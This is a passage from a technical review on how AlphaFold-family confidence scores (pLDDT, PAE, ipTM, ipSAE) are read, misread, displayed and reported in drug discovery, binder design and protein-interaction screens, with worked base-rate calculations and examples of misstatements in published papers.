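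*Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) tested four co-folding programs on a larger benchmark, Runs N' Poses, which contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the programs' training cut-off. The programs became less accurate as the complexes became less like the training data. The preprint concludes that they "largely memorise ligand poses". The journal version, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, describes limited generalization instead, which fits the evidence better because any method that learns from examples will probably do worse on unfamiliar cases. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) examines three of the complexes more closely and finds that the program is biased towards poses that resemble its training set.

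In most of the failures, the program predicts the pocket correctly and misplaces only the ligand, so a chemist who checks the protein's pLDDT would see nothing wrong. The ligand's score is more relevant, but a cut-off chosen on one benchmark may not suit another, as reviewers of the preprint warned when its appendix proposed thresholds for ipTM. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) instead uses 25 predicted poses for each complex and treats agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. However, the poses can also agree when they are wrong, because a program that has memorized an incorrect pose can produce it repeatedly.

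### Docking into predicted structures

A chemist can also take only the protein's structure from AlphaFold and use separate docking software to search for molecules that fit its pocket. One study did this with billions of compounds. Its first author, Jiankun Lyu, says in Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery. But only if we can trust it* that the team expected AlphaFold 2 models to do worse than experimental structures. For the two drug targets they tested, the predicted structures were as good a starting point as the experimental ones for finding molecules that bind.

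This is good evidence that a predicted pocket can be accurate enough for drug discovery, despite the side-chain errors that AlphaFold makes even at high pLDDT. It is weaker evidence about any particular pocket. Lyu estimates that a predicted structure could significantly speed up a project in about a third of cases. Two targets are too few to show which cases those are, or whether pLDDT identifies them. The team also tested molecules in the laboratory to find out which ones bind.

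### Filtering designed proteins

Protein designers depend on confidence scores more than most users do. A typical program proposes thousands of new proteins that might bind a target, and the designers predict the structure of each complex and send only the best-scoring proteins to the laboratory. Some programs, including BindCraft and BoltzGen, also use a structure predictor during design, adjusting the sequence to improve the predictor's output. BindCraft's developers have reported designs that bind in the laboratory, so Feldman and colleagues go too far in warning that this approach can't work if the predictor barely responds to changes in sequence. In their own data, predicted contacts between chains changed after far fewer substitutions than predicted folds did. With 20% of residues replaced, about half of the predicted interfaces no longer matched the original.

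The best argument for the scores is that they help designers discard bad designs. Harman and Murakowska, in *Overconfident*, compared Boltz-2's scores with binding measurements for tens of thousands of designed and natural pairs. They used ipSAE, the score that counts only residue pairs with low PAE. Filtering by ipSAE removed many proteins that don't bind, but the score could not rank the remaining ones by affinity, and many high-scoring designs failed.

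Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 designs, of which 50 would bind, and filters them with a score that passes 80% of the binders and 40% of the rest. The laboratory then has to test 420 designs, of which 40 bind. It avoids 580 tests and misses ten binders, which is a worthwhile trade. But under 10% of the designs that passed bind, so a designer would be wrong to read a pass as meaning that a design will probably bind.

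For small antibodies called VHHs, Harman and Murakowska report a true positive rate of 17.2% and a false positive rate of 19.6% with their best settings. These are probably percentages of all the pairs tested, because if they were rates in the usual sense, the score would be worse than guessing. If so, about 47% of the pairs that passed the cut-off bound.

The score did worst on one set of VHHs that differed from known antibodies by a single mutation, where it was no better than random selection. In a second set of single mutants, made to bind newly designed proteins, ranking by score enriched binders about fivefold. Harman and Murakowska suggest that the sets differed because Boltz-2 had trained on structures of the known antibodies but not on the designed proteins. If so, familiarity made the score less useful, which is surprising but fits the earlier tests, in which programs returned a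 memorized structure despite the change. Harman and Murakowska write for a company that produces binding data, and their recommendation to train future scores on such data suits its business. However, their results reflect poorly on a tool that the company uses, as does the rest of the field.

Zhao and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about filtering. In their benchmark, model rankings were better at picking out strong variants than at excluding weak ones. When they discarded the lowest-ranked 30% of variants, 64% of those discarded by the two best methods were worse than the original antibody, compared with 55% for random choice. Neither method was a structure predictor's confidence score, but the two studies probably differ mainly because they tried to discard different things. Harman and Murakowska's sets include many proteins that don't fit their target at all, which a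 structure predictor can detect. Zhao and colleagues mostly compared close variants of antibodies that already had a known way of binding, so the variants differed in how strongly they bound.

Protein designers have known for some time that confidence in a predicted structure is a weak guide to binding. In a public contest to design binders for the cancer-related protein EGFR, ipTM separated binders from non-binders with an area under the curve of only 0.64. The organizers called such metrics "insufficiently predictive" of binding or affinity. Laboratories still use them, partly because they repeatedly rank among the best available predictors in retrospective studies.

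In the same paper that calls the scores heuristic, Zhao and colleagues also used confidence in the predicted complex as one of several filters when designing new versions of an influenza antibody. All 21 designs they tested gave a binding signal against a strain the original antibody does not detectably bind. The result is impressive for the whole procedure, but they didn't test any of the designs the filters had rejected, so nobody knows whether the confidence score contributed.

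## Interface scores read as the chance that two proteins interact

Many biologists now use AlphaFold to predict whether proteins bind, not just how. They pair a protein with hundreds or thousands of candidates, predict a complex for each pair, and keep the pairs whose ipTM is above a cutoff, often 0.6 or 0.8. But ipTM estimates how accurately a model places the chains relative to one another. Reading it as the probability that the proteins interact is most misleading in large screens, where almost none of the pairs do.

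### Where the cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.8 come from

AlphaFold returns a complex for any two sequences, whether or not the proteins bind, and does not directly measure how likely they are to interact, as Mischley, Maier and colleagues point out in *PPIscreenML is a method for structure-based screening of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold*. Researchers use its confidence scores instead. Bryant, Pozzati and Elofsson (2022), in *Improved prediction of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold2*, built a score to estimate the quality of a predicted complex and found that it also helped to identify interacting pairs. At a cutoff that let through 1% of non-interacting pairs, the score identified 51% of interacting pairs.

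The cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.8 appear in the FAQ of AlphaFold Server, DeepMind's website for running AlphaFold 3. Genz, Nair and colleagues summarize the FAQ's advice in *Assessing scoring metrics for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 protein complex predictions*: an ipTM above 0.8 indicates a high-quality prediction, one below 0.6 suggests a failed prediction, and anything in between could be right or wrong. This advice is about the quality of a predicted structure and doesn't cover how often two proteins that never bind will score above 0.8.

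Genz and colleagues looked for a single cutoff within the grey zone. They predicted 223 complexes of two different proteins with known structures and compared the models with experiment using DockQ, which rates from 0 to 1 how well a predicted contact surface matches the real one. They counted a model as correct if its DockQ was at least 0.23. The best ipTM cutoff was 0.65 for ColabFold, a widely used version of AlphaFold 2, and 0.70 for AlphaFold 3. These cutoffs correctly classified 82% to 87% of the models in the grey zone. But all 223 pairs were known to interact, and Genz and colleagues advise caution about using the scores to decide whether two proteins bind.

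A strict cutoff also misses real complexes. *High-Throughput Prediction of Protein–Protein Interactions Uncovers Hidden Molecular Networks* reports ipTM for 408 known homodimers (complexes of two copies of the same protein). Of these, 72% reached 0.8 and 88% reached 0.6.

### Why a correct contact can have a low ipTM

Many users have noticed that ipTM rises when they trim two proteins to the parts that touch, even though the predicted contact stays the same. In *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, Dunbrack (2025) traced this to how ipTM is calculated. Even for the best alignment, the score is averaged over a whole chain, including disordered tails and domains that take no part in the contact.

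Dunbrack demonstrated the effect with KRAS, a signalling protein often mutated in cancer, and the domain of RAF1 that binds it. With only the folded domains, ipTM was 0.9. Adding an artificial floppy tail to RAF1 made no difference, because an alignment on a RAF1 residue at the contact still gave high credit to every residue in KRAS. The score fell only when both proteins had tails. With 120 extra residues on each, 41% of the KRAS chain was disordered, and the best alignment gave about

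0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.61

AlphaFold's actual output was 0.59. By the usual cutoffs, the same contact had gone from a high-quality prediction to a likely failure.

Dunbrack's alternative, ipSAE, averages only over residues with a low PAE:

ipSAE(A→B) = max over i in A of the mean of 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ/d₀)²), over residues j in B with PAEᵢⱼ below a cutoff

The program repeats the calculation with the chains swapped and takes the higher value. Dunbrack suggests a cutoff of 10 or 15 Å. When KRAS and RAF1 both had long tails, ipSAE was 0.8.

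Even two proteins that don't bind can have a few residue pairs with a fairly low PAE, so discarding the bad pairs isn't enough. RAF1 and RIPK1, for example, are not known to interact, but they scored 0.46 with a cutoff of 15 Å and AlphaFold's usual d₀, which depends on the full length of both chains. Dunbrack therefore calculates d₀ from the number of residues that pass the cutoff. Only 75 passed here, which reduced d₀ from 11.75 to 3.05 Å. With the smaller d₀, an error of 10 Å counts as 0.09 instead of 0.58, and the proteins' score fell to 0.04.

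Some of Dunbrack's other examples show how badly ipTM can rank full-length proteins. The ipSAE values use a cutoff of 10 Å.

| Proteins | What is known about the model | ipTM | ipSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDM2 and p53 | correct to within about 1.3 Å | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| MAPK10 and SH3BP5 | wrong part of SH3BP5 in the binding site | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| RAF1 kinase domain and lysozyme | presumably do not bind | 0.39 | 0.01 |

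The correct model has the lowest ipTM of the three. A biologist who ranked these pairs by ipTM would place a chance pairing with lysozyme, an egg-white enzyme, above one of the best-known interactions in cancer biology.

To test the scores on more than a few examples, Dunbrack also ran a benchmark on 40 complexes with little sequence similarity to AlphaFold's training data and 70 false pairs made by shuffling the complexes' members. With full-length sequences, true and false pairs overlapped at ipTM values between 0.3 and 0.7, and ipSAE separated them better. But the benchmark is small, and Dunbrack shows the separation as score distributions without giving error rates. Dunbrack also says more tests are needed to show whether ipSAE can rank models of the same complex by accuracy.

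ipSAE cutoffs don't transfer between programs any more than other scores do. Dunbrack (2026), in *Rēs ipSAE adhūc loquuntur*, extends the score to small molecules and proposes a threshold of 0.5 for AlphaFold 3 but 0.8 for Boltz-2.

### Confident contacts that don't exist

Even without the distortion from tails, AlphaFold can be confident about a contact between proteins that don't bind. Narrowe and Elofsson (2026), in *Reliable identification of homodimers using AlphaFold*, measured how often this happens with AlphaFold-Multimer. Their true pairs were 139 complexes of two different proteins and 716 homodimers, all released after AlphaFold-Multimer's training cutoff. For false pairs, they made about 290 random pairings of different proteins. They also modeled as homodimers 1,367 proteins that the PDB lists as single chains or as bound to a different protein.

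The study ranked the predictions by AlphaFold-Multimer's ranking score, which is mostly ipTM, and set the cutoff so that 1% of false pairs passed. At that cutoff, AlphaFold found 81% of the true pairs of different proteins but only 22% of the homodimers. When 5% of false pairs passed, it found 86% and 59%. The study's preprint reported 63% and 18% at the 1% cutoff, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap was large in both versions.

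True pairs had similar scores in both groups. The gap came from the false pairs, since many of the false homodimers scored above 0.8 and none of the random pairs did. Narrowe and Elofsson found that proteins structurally similar to these false homodimers often do pair with copies of themselves. Related proteins can differ in whether they self-pair even when their folds are similar, and AlphaFold may be predicting an arrangement that is real in the relatives but not in the protein itself.

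ipSAE doesn't fix this problem. On the held-out proteins, it found 21% to 23% of homodimers at the 1% level, compared with 23% to 27% for ipTM. A model that also used information about relatives found 36%, although that improvement was not statistically significant. Some of the false homodimers may also be real, since it is hard to prove that a protein never pairs with itself and PDB annotations contain errors.

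Random pairs of different proteins are also an easy test. Mischley and colleagues made a harder one by taking 1,481 known complexes and replacing both partners with proteins of similar shape. ipTM separated true complexes from these lookalikes with an area under the curve of 0.84, and a classifier the team trained for the task reached 0.88. But even the classifier found only 16% of the true complexes when its cutoff let through 1% of lookalikes. One of the paper's reviewers objected that some lookalikes might bind weakly, which would make the task look harder than it is.

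### Two million false hits

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but humans have about 200 million possible pairs of different proteins. Mischley and colleagues cite an estimate of 74,000 to 200,000 real interactions among them. Suppose that a laboratory screens every pair, that 200,000 are real, and that AlphaFold performs as well as it did on Narrowe and Elofsson's pairs of different proteins:

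True hits: 0.81 × 200,000 = 162,000

False hits: 0.01 × 199,800,000 ≈ 2,000,000

Share of hits that are real: 162,000 ÷ 2,160,000 ≈ 7.5%

If there are 74,000 real interactions, the share of the screen's hits that are real falls to about 3%. Using the preprint's 63% instead of 81% gives about 6%.

The result is very different for homodimers. Narrowe and Elofsson cite estimates that 20% to 45% of proteins pair with themselves. The table applies the 20% figure to 20,000 human proteins.

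| | Two different proteins | A protein with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 200 million | 20,000 |
| Real interactions | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Real interactions found | 162,000 (81%) | 880 (22%) |
| False hits (1% of the rest) | 2 million | 160 |
| Share of hits that are real | 7.5% | 85% |

AlphaFold is much worse at recognizing homodimers than heterodimers, yet a homodimer hit is over ten times as likely to be real. This is entirely because real interactions are more common among the homodimer candidates, a base rate that AlphaFold's scores do not take into account. The same score can therefore be good evidence of an interaction in one screen and poor evidence in another.

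A stricter cutoff would reduce false hits, but a benchmark with 290 false pairs can't show whether any cutoff is strict enough. For nine in ten hits to be real with the same 162,000 true hits, only about one false pair in 11,000 could pass. None of the 290 scored above 0.8, but there would be about a 5% chance of that even if 1% of all false pairs scored that high. *DirectContacts2*, a map of human protein interactions, was tested on a benchmark with 29,995 false pairs, weighted to represent one real interaction per 1,000 false ones. Even that many false pairs are barely enough to detect an error rate of one in 11,000.

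AlphaFold 3 may do better than 1% at high cutoffs. *Predicting the protein interaction landscape of a free-living bacterium with pooled-AlphaFold3* covers all 113,050 pairs of proteins in *Mycoplasma genitalium*, and 98.9% had an ipTM of 0.2 or less. At most 1.1% could have passed a cutoff of 0.8, and probably far fewer did. The 81% is probably too high for many real interactions, though, because the benchmark complexes were stable enough for someone to determine their structures, and weak or brief contacts are likely harder to detect.

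### Choosing pairs before the prediction

Biologists rarely test every pair. They usually have some reason to suspect an interaction, such as two proteins occurring in the same part of the cell, and this changes the base rate. With the same error rates, the share of real hits depends on how many of the tested pairs truly interact:

| Real interactions among the pairs tested | Share of hits that are real |
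|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% |

The false-positive rate might not stay at 1%, though, if a biologist tests one receptor against a family of similar signalling proteins. Those candidates resemble the true partner, much like Mischley and colleagues' lookalikes.

Large projects filter pairs by computer, partly because predicting 200 million complexes would take too much computation. In *Proteome-wide in silico screening for human protein-protein interactions*, Schmid, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ranked all human protein pairs with a classifier trained on biological data, then ran AlphaFold-Multimer on only the top 1.6 million. If half of 200,000 real interactions passed that step, one tested pair in 16 would be real, and at the rates above, about 84% of hits would be real interactions. The screen could not find the other 100,000 interactions because the classifier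 would have removed them before testing.

After filtering, Schmid and colleagues used a second classifier instead of relying on AlphaFold's scores. It combines features of the predicted structure with other biological evidence, and they used it to identify about 16,000 high-confidence pairs. Schmid and Walter (2025) had built the classifier in *Predictomes, a classifier-curated database of AlphaFold-modeled protein-protein interactions* because the standard scores did not reliably separate relevant interactions from the many false positives.

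Zhang, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the human interactome*, screened all 200 million pairs of human proteins, using much larger sequence alignments and a network trained on contacts between protein domains. They predicted 18,316 interactions and expect 90% of them to be real. That would be about 16,500, or 8% of all human protein interactions if there are 200,000. The 90% applies to the whole list, which includes 5,578 new interactions. The others already had some support, so most of the roughly 1,800 errors could be among the new ones. If all the errors were there, a third of the new interactions would be false.

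### How biologists read the scores

A reviewer of Mischley and colleagues' paper reports seeing people treat a decent AlphaFold model of two proteins as "strong support" for an interaction, and even plan experiments around it. The reviewer also objects that the paper's benchmark has one false pair for each true one, while a real screen has a thousand or more false pairs for each true one. The first remark is one specialist's impression, but published statements that fit it are easy to find.

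*Approaches to deorphanize secretome*, a review of methods for matching secreted proteins to their receptors, says that AlphaFold-Multimer and similar programs provide "quantitative estimates of interaction likelihood". *Scores for assessing predicted structures*, training material from the Australian Protein Design Initiative, says that an ipTM above 0.6 means "might be a real complex" and one above 0.8 means "probably a real complex". A student could easily conclude that the two proteins probably bind.

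Another review, *Strategies for Survival of Staphylococcus aureus in Host Cells*, treats a sum of ipTM and pTM of at least 0.75 as a sign of a "stronger interaction". That confuses confidence with binding strength, and the threshold is very low. A model with a pTM of 0.5 and an ipTM of 0.25 would pass, even though it is a likely failure under AlphaFold Server's guidance. The review does add that some of the predictions are wrong and that experiments remain the gold standard.

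The cutoff of 0.8 has also become a rule for judging other people's work. A PREreview by a graduate class at the University at Buffalo criticizes a preprint for using an ipTM cutoff of 0.32 to predict how many copies of a protein assemble, objecting that "the standard in the field is 0.8 to confirm oligomerization states". The students were right to ask whether a model with a score of 0.32 would show the correct contact. But the preprint had tested its cutoff on proteins whose number of copies was known, and the guidance behind 0.8 is about the quality of a model, not about confirming an assembly.

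These examples show that the misreading occurs among researchers and teachers, but not how common it is.

### The complexes in the AlphaFold database

The AlphaFold database's maintainers had to decide which complexes to show to users who might read them this way. In March 2026, they added about 1.75 million homodimers, chosen from 23.4 million predictions. Han and colleagues picked the selection rule by testing four scores on 1,968 homodimers and 2,211 single-chain proteins from the PDB. ipSAE separated the two groups best. The team calculated it in both directions and used the lower value, which is stricter than Dunbrack's choice. They required that value to be at least 0.6, along with an average pLDDT of at least 70 and no more than 10 clashes between backbone atoms.

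In the test, 86% of the proteins that passed the ipSAE cutoff were real homodimers, and 66% of the real homodimers passed. Those figures imply that about 10% of the single-chain proteins also passed. Nearly half of the test proteins were homodimers, which is close to the estimated share in bacteria and archaea. If the share were only 20%, as estimated for two eukaryotes, about 63% of the proteins that passed would be real homodimers at the same error rates.

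Neither percentage can be applied directly to the database. If 10% of all proteins that don't form homodimers had passed, they would make up most of the 7.5% of predictions that the database accepted. The false-positive rate must be lower for typical proteins or after the other two filters, and the share of real homodimers among the 1.75 million is unknown.

The website sorts the accepted homodimers into three groups to help users who are less familiar with confidence scores.

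| Label | ipSAE | Entries | Han and colleagues' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high confidence | 0.8 or above | 972,625 | high-accuracy interface |
| Confident | 0.7 to 0.8 | 438,879 | correct, well-resolved interaction likely |
| Low confidence | 0.6 to 0.7 | 342,738 | some sign of interaction; interpret with caution |

A fifth of the entries in Han and colleagues' "high-confidence" set are therefore labelled "low confidence". The descriptions also sometimes refer to the model's accuracy and sometimes to whether the interaction exists. A user could reasonably take "very high confidence" to mean that the protein almost certainly pairs with itself, but nobody has measured whether it does for these entries.

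Han and colleagues were more cautious about complexes of two different proteins. They predicted 7.6 million, taken from a database of reported physical interactions, and about 57,000 passed the same filters. Pairs with similar lengths and sequences passed more often, which suggested the rule favoured complexes resembling homodimers. The team held back the complexes of two different proteins until it could calibrate the cutoffs for them. It also offered the rejected homodimers only for bulk download, not on the website, partly to reduce "the risk of over-interpretation in routine biological use". There were about 18 million of these, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*.

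In September 2026, the database added 5,279 complexes of two different viral proteins and 2,749 viral homodimers, all described as high-confidence. They come from a screen of 2,812 viral proteomes that Han, Narain and colleagues report in *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*. The researchers grouped similar contacts and found that 29.5% of the groups had no detectable match among experimentally determined contacts. Virologists could learn the most from predictions in these groups, but they also have the least independent evidence that those proteins bind.

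## How scores are displayed, stored and restated in papers

For a protein of 300 residues, AlphaFold 2 outputs 300 pLDDT values and a matrix of 90,000 PAE values. Someone who reads about the prediction in a paper may see only a picture in four colours, an average score, or the words "high-quality model". Most of the steps between the output and the paper only discard information, but storing pLDDT in the coordinate file can lead some software to treat high confidence as low and low confidence as high.

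### The four colours

The AlphaFold database colours each residue according to which of four confidence bands it falls in. EMBL-EBI labels the bands "very high", "confident", "low" and "very low", and has also called the second band "high". ChimeraX, a widely used program for viewing structures, has its own AlphaFold palette, which blends from one colour to the next.

| pLDDT | Label | Database colour | ChimeraX palette |
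|---|---|---|---|
| above 90 | Very high | blue | light blue to blue |
| 70 to 90 | Confident | light blue | yellow through green to light blue |
| 50 to 70 | Low | yellow | orange to yellow |
| below 50 | Very low | orange | red to orange |

The AlphaFold database's colour scheme gives residues that score 71 and 89 the same colour, but gives residues that score 69 and 71 different colours and nearly opposite labels. UCSF RBVI's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* (2026), a help page from the program's developers, discourages the scheme because it makes scores just above 70 look "deceptively more confident" than scores just below.

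But having two palettes causes its own confusion. On the ChimeraX mailing list, Obarska (2024) reported that colleagues had opened a model with the program's "alphafold" palette and taken yellow to mean a score below 70, as it does in the database, when in ChimeraX a residue that scores 80 can still look yellowish. The mismatch was most obvious with AlphaFold 3 models, which had more scores between 70 and 90. Tom Goddard, who designed the ChimeraX palette, defended it as more informative and said that an author who wants to look optimistic can choose the database's colours, which show all scores in the 70s as light blue. Goddard added that any published figure needs a colour key.

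### The average over a whole protein

Many people first encounter pLDDT as a single number. A University of Texas online textbook notes that the American PDB site shows a global pLDDT at the top of each computed model's entry, and teaches that this number should be at least 70. The entry also has a bar chart of how many residues fall into each pLDDT band, which is more useful because very different proteins can have the same average.

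Suppose a protein has 300 residues, of which 240 score 95 and 60 score 40. The average is

(240 × 95 + 60 × 40) ÷ 300 = 84

An average of 84 falls in the "confident" band, although no individual residue's score does. If the 60 low-scoring residues form the loop that closes over the active site, a chemist can't tell from the average that the loop scored poorly. A biologist who trims off those residues raises the average to 95, but the prediction for the remaining residues is no better.

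The average can also be too pessimistic. If half of a protein scores 95 and the other half 35, the average is 65. A student who applied the textbook's cut-off would reject the model, even though half the chain is probably excellent. The cambiotraining course warns about both mistakes.

A high average pLDDT is also weaker evidence for a short sequence than for a long one. Varadi, Tsenkov and Velankar (2023), in *Challenges in bridging the gap between protein structure prediction and functional interpretation*, describe a study by Monzon and colleagues of short sequences that probably aren't real proteins, because they come from stretches of DNA wrongly identified as genes. The shorter the sequence, the higher its average pLDDT tended to be.

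ColabFold also ranks its models of a single chain by pLDDT, according to EMBL-EBI's *Outputs from ColabFold*. The top-ranked model may not have the best prediction of the few residues the user cares about.

### The PAE plot

PAE has a value for every pair of residues, so programs can't attach it to single atoms as they do pLDDT. AlphaFold writes it to a separate file, so a biologist who receives only the coordinates has no PAE. I2BC's *Learning how to manipulate and visualise protein structures* explains that ChimeraX users have to open an error-plot tool, select the model and find the matching file. The plot appears as a square heat map in its own panel.

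A paper may put the heat map in the supplement or omit it. Without it, a reader has no warning that the arrangement of the domains in a model like MDC1's is meaningless.

ChimeraX can restore some of this information to the picture by grouping residues that have low PAE with one another and giving each group its own colour on the structure. The grouping depends on the PAE threshold. *AlphaFold Error Estimates* (Goddard, 2022) shows this with a prediction of two paired copies of a DNA topoisomerase. The crystal structure differs from the prediction in how the copies pair and in the shape of each copy. With the default threshold, the colouring wrongly suggested that each copy had the correct fold. A stricter threshold revealed the uncertainty within each copy.

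### A column meant for B-factors

A coordinate file has a line for each atom, with its position and its B-factor. AlphaFold puts pLDDT in the B-factor column, which most viewers can already use to colour a structure. But a high B-factor means that an atom's position is uncertain, and a high pLDDT means the opposite.

PyMOL, another popular viewer, colours high B-factors red and low ones blue by default. Leipzig University's *Color AlphaFold predictions according to the pLDDT value*, a PyMOL tutorial, warns that this is the reverse of the usual AlphaFold colouring and gives a command to flip it. The tutorial correctly describes the blue parts of its example as high-confidence, but later mistakenly says that the predicted and experimental structures match best in regions with "low pLDDT values (blue)".

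Two viewers, FirstGlance in Jmol and iCn3D, protect users from this by automatically reversing the colours for predicted models, according to Proteopedia. ChimeraX uses its AlphaFold palette when it makes the prediction itself, but a user who reopens the file later needs to type a command to restore it. In the forum thread *Alphafold 3 pLDDT coloring scheme in chimerax*, a user who followed advice to click the B-factor button got a model in red, white and blue, and asked how to get the colours of the AlphaFold website.

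Some published papers also reverse the usual confidence colours. *Development of GFP-expressing infectious clones for PRRSV using TAR cloning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a study of a pig virus, colours confident regions red and uncertain ones blue. *Cracking AlphaFold2* (Boland and Ayres, 2024), a paper about teaching structure prediction to undergraduates, does the same. Both papers explain their colours, but a reader who assumes the usual scheme will mistake confident regions for uncertain ones.

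The scale of the column varies as well. Herráez notes in *Color protein residues by pLDDT score* that ESMFold writes pLDDT from 0 to 1, while AlphaFold writes it from 0 to 100. RoseTTAFold uses the column for an estimated error in ångströms. A value of 0.9 could therefore be a very high score from ESMFold, a very low one from AlphaFold, or an error slightly smaller than the length of a chemical bond from RoseTTAFold.

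### How Phenix converts pLDDT

The reversal causes problems in molecular replacement, where a crystallographer uses a predicted model to recover missing phases. The software gives less weight to atoms with high B-factors. If the AlphaFold file has not been converted, the software gives the least weight to the residues predicted with the most confidence, which makes the structure harder to solve, according to *Putting AlphaFold models to work with phenix.process_predicted_model and ISOLDE* (2022).

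That paper describes a tool in Phenix that fixes the problem. Its documentation, by Terwilliger, Millan Nebot and Croll, in *Processing AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold and other predicted models*, gives two formulas. The first converts pLDDT to an estimated error in ångströms:

error = 1.5 × exp[4 × (0.7 − pLDDT/100)]

The second is the usual formula for calculating B-factor from fluctuation, with the estimated error in place of the fluctuation, so B is about 26.3 × error².

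For a pLDDT of 90, the expression in square brackets is −0.8. The error is 1.5 × 0.449, or 0.67 Å, and the B-factor is 26.3 × 0.67², or about 12. For a pLDDT of 50, the expression is +0.8, the error is 1.5 × 2.226, or 3.34 Å, and the B-factor is about 293.

The last column of the table shows the error that a program would infer if it took the raw pLDDT for a B-factor.

| pLDDT | Estimated error | Converted B-factor | Error inferred without conversion |
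|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 Å | 5 | 1.95 Å |
| 90 | 0.67 Å | 12 | 1.85 Å |
| 70 | 1.50 Å | 59 | 1.63 Å |
| 50 | 3.34 Å | 293 | 1.38 Å |

Without conversion, the program would treat a residue scored 50 as slightly more reliable than one scored 90, when its estimated error is actually about five times as large.

The formula also shows how uneven the database's colour bands are. Residues that score 89 and 71 are both light blue, with estimated errors of 0.70 and 1.44 Å. A residue that scores 69 is yellow, although its estimated error of 1.56 Å is only 0.12 Å higher than that of the residue that scores 71.

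After the conversion, the Phenix tool by default deletes residues with a pLDDT below 70, because badly folded stretches often collide with neighbouring molecules when the software packs the model into the crystal. If the user supplies the PAE file, the tool also groups residues whose PAE with one another is below 5 Å and writes each group as a separate chain, so the crystallographer can place each domain without relying on the predicted arrangement. This works only for single-chain predictions, and the paper advises also trying larger pieces in case the arrangement is right.

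The conversion is approximate. Its first formula is empirical and comes from a 2021 paper by Hiranuma and colleagues on refining protein models. For residues that score above 90, the formula gives a root-mean-square error of 0.67 Å or less. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared predictions with crystal structures, and their median error and share of large errors for these residues imply a root-mean-square error of at least 0.74 Å. Some of the difference probably comes from shifted domains, which the tool handles by splitting the model.

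Even so, the tool is a good example of software that interprets confidence scores correctly for the user. A crystallographer who runs it doesn't need to remember whether a higher pLDDT means more confidence, what a score of 70 means or how to read a PAE plot. The output contains ordinary B-factors, which later programs interpret correctly.

Some people skip the tool. In *pruning & confidence of AlphaFold models for MR*, a thread on a crystallographers' mailing list, Read (2026) urged colleagues never to use a model straight from AlphaFold, "because we keep seeing people making this mistake". Another member, Harry Powell, suggested adding a properly named confidence field to mmCIF, the newer of the two common file formats. Read replied that AlphaFold's mmCIF files already list pLDDT under its own name in a separate section, but still label it as a B-factor beside each atom. Many people also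 prefer the older format, which they can read by eye, and some programs can't read the newer one.

### Misstatements in published papers

Authors who use AlphaFold often describe its scores in their own words, and some get them wrong.

*Genome evolution of Kaposi sarcoma-associated herpesvirus (KSHV)* (Moorad, Peng and colleagues, 2025) states that closely related sequences "will have higher PAE scores" because AlphaFold relies on sequence alignments. Lower PAE is better, and additional related sequences usually improve a prediction, so PAE should tend to fall. The authors probably meant "better" scores, since the same paragraph correctly explains that a low PAE between two domains means a confident prediction of their arrangement. But a reader who remembers only the first statement will read the paper's heat maps backwards. The paper also says pLDDT represents the predicted "side-chain torsional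 angles", but AlphaFold 2's pLDDT doesn't cover side chains.

In the pig virus study, Zhang, Qian and colleagues give the pTM scale as 0 to 100, but it runs from 0 to 1. A reader who relied on their description would mistake an excellent score of 0.9 for a very poor one. The error had no visible effect on the study, because they judged their models by pLDDT. They also treat the close match between predictions for two strains of the virus as "confirming their reliability", although the same network made both predictions.

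Boland and Ayres say that lDDT is superposition-free, "meaning it does not require a reference structure". Superposition-free means only that the calculation doesn't lay one structure over the other. They seem to have confused lDDT, which needs an experimental structure, with pLDDT, which doesn't. They also say that AlphaFold calculates PAE by overlaying the model on itself, which would give an error of zero everywhere.

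These mistakes could matter more in a teaching paper. The 64 students in the class learned that lDDT measures the "plausibility" of a group of atoms, a definition that leaves out the comparison with experiment. Boland and Ayres offer their slides and worksheet to other instructors. They surveyed students' attitudes to biochemistry and computing, so the results don't show whether the students could interpret a score afterwards.

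All three papers give the usual pLDDT cut-offs of 90, 70 and 50 more or less correctly. Their mistakes are about what the scores measure and which scale the scores use. Perhaps authors pick up the cut-offs from colour keys and help pages without the definitions behind them, but three papers are too few to establish that. The papers appear here because they contain errors, so they are not a representative sample of the literature and can't be used to estimate an error rate.

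### What papers should report

Two sets of guidelines are meant to let readers of a paper judge a prediction for themselves. An online guide from Australian Structural Biology Computing warns that a model presented without enough information may look more certain than it is. Rennie and Oliver's review gives guidelines for predictions that aren't already in a public database.

| Item | Australian guide | Rennie and Oliver |
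|---|---|---|
| pLDDT | model coloured by score, with a colour key | at least in a figure, preferably also as a file |
| PAE | plot with a colour key | at least in a figure, preferably also as a file |
| pTM and ipTM | in a figure or table | not in the minimum list |
| Model files | all five models, with their PAE files and the input sequences | model files |
| Methods | program, version, sequence databases and settings | details such as version, templates and final relaxation of the model |
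| Depth of the sequence alignment | recommended as good practice | may be useful |

The Australian guide also recommends labelling predicted structures as predictions, so that nobody mistakes them for experimental ones. It recommends showing all five models superimposed, because visible differences among them can reveal a problem that doesn't show in a picture of the top-ranked model alone.

Both sets of guidelines are voluntary. The Australian guide describes itself as a way to help newcomers and encourage discussion, and states that it is expected to change. Neither guide names a journal that enforces its recommendations or reports how many papers follow them. An audit would need to check a random sample of papers for each item in the table and for correct descriptions of the scores in the text.

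Journals don't always require papers to give confidence values or share model files. Zhang, Qian and colleagues used predicted structures of two viral polymerases to explain why some drugs work against the virus. In their results section, they call the models high quality based on pLDDT but don't give a value. They report in their data statement that the study generated no datasets, although Rennie and Oliver recommend in their guidelines that the model files be shared.

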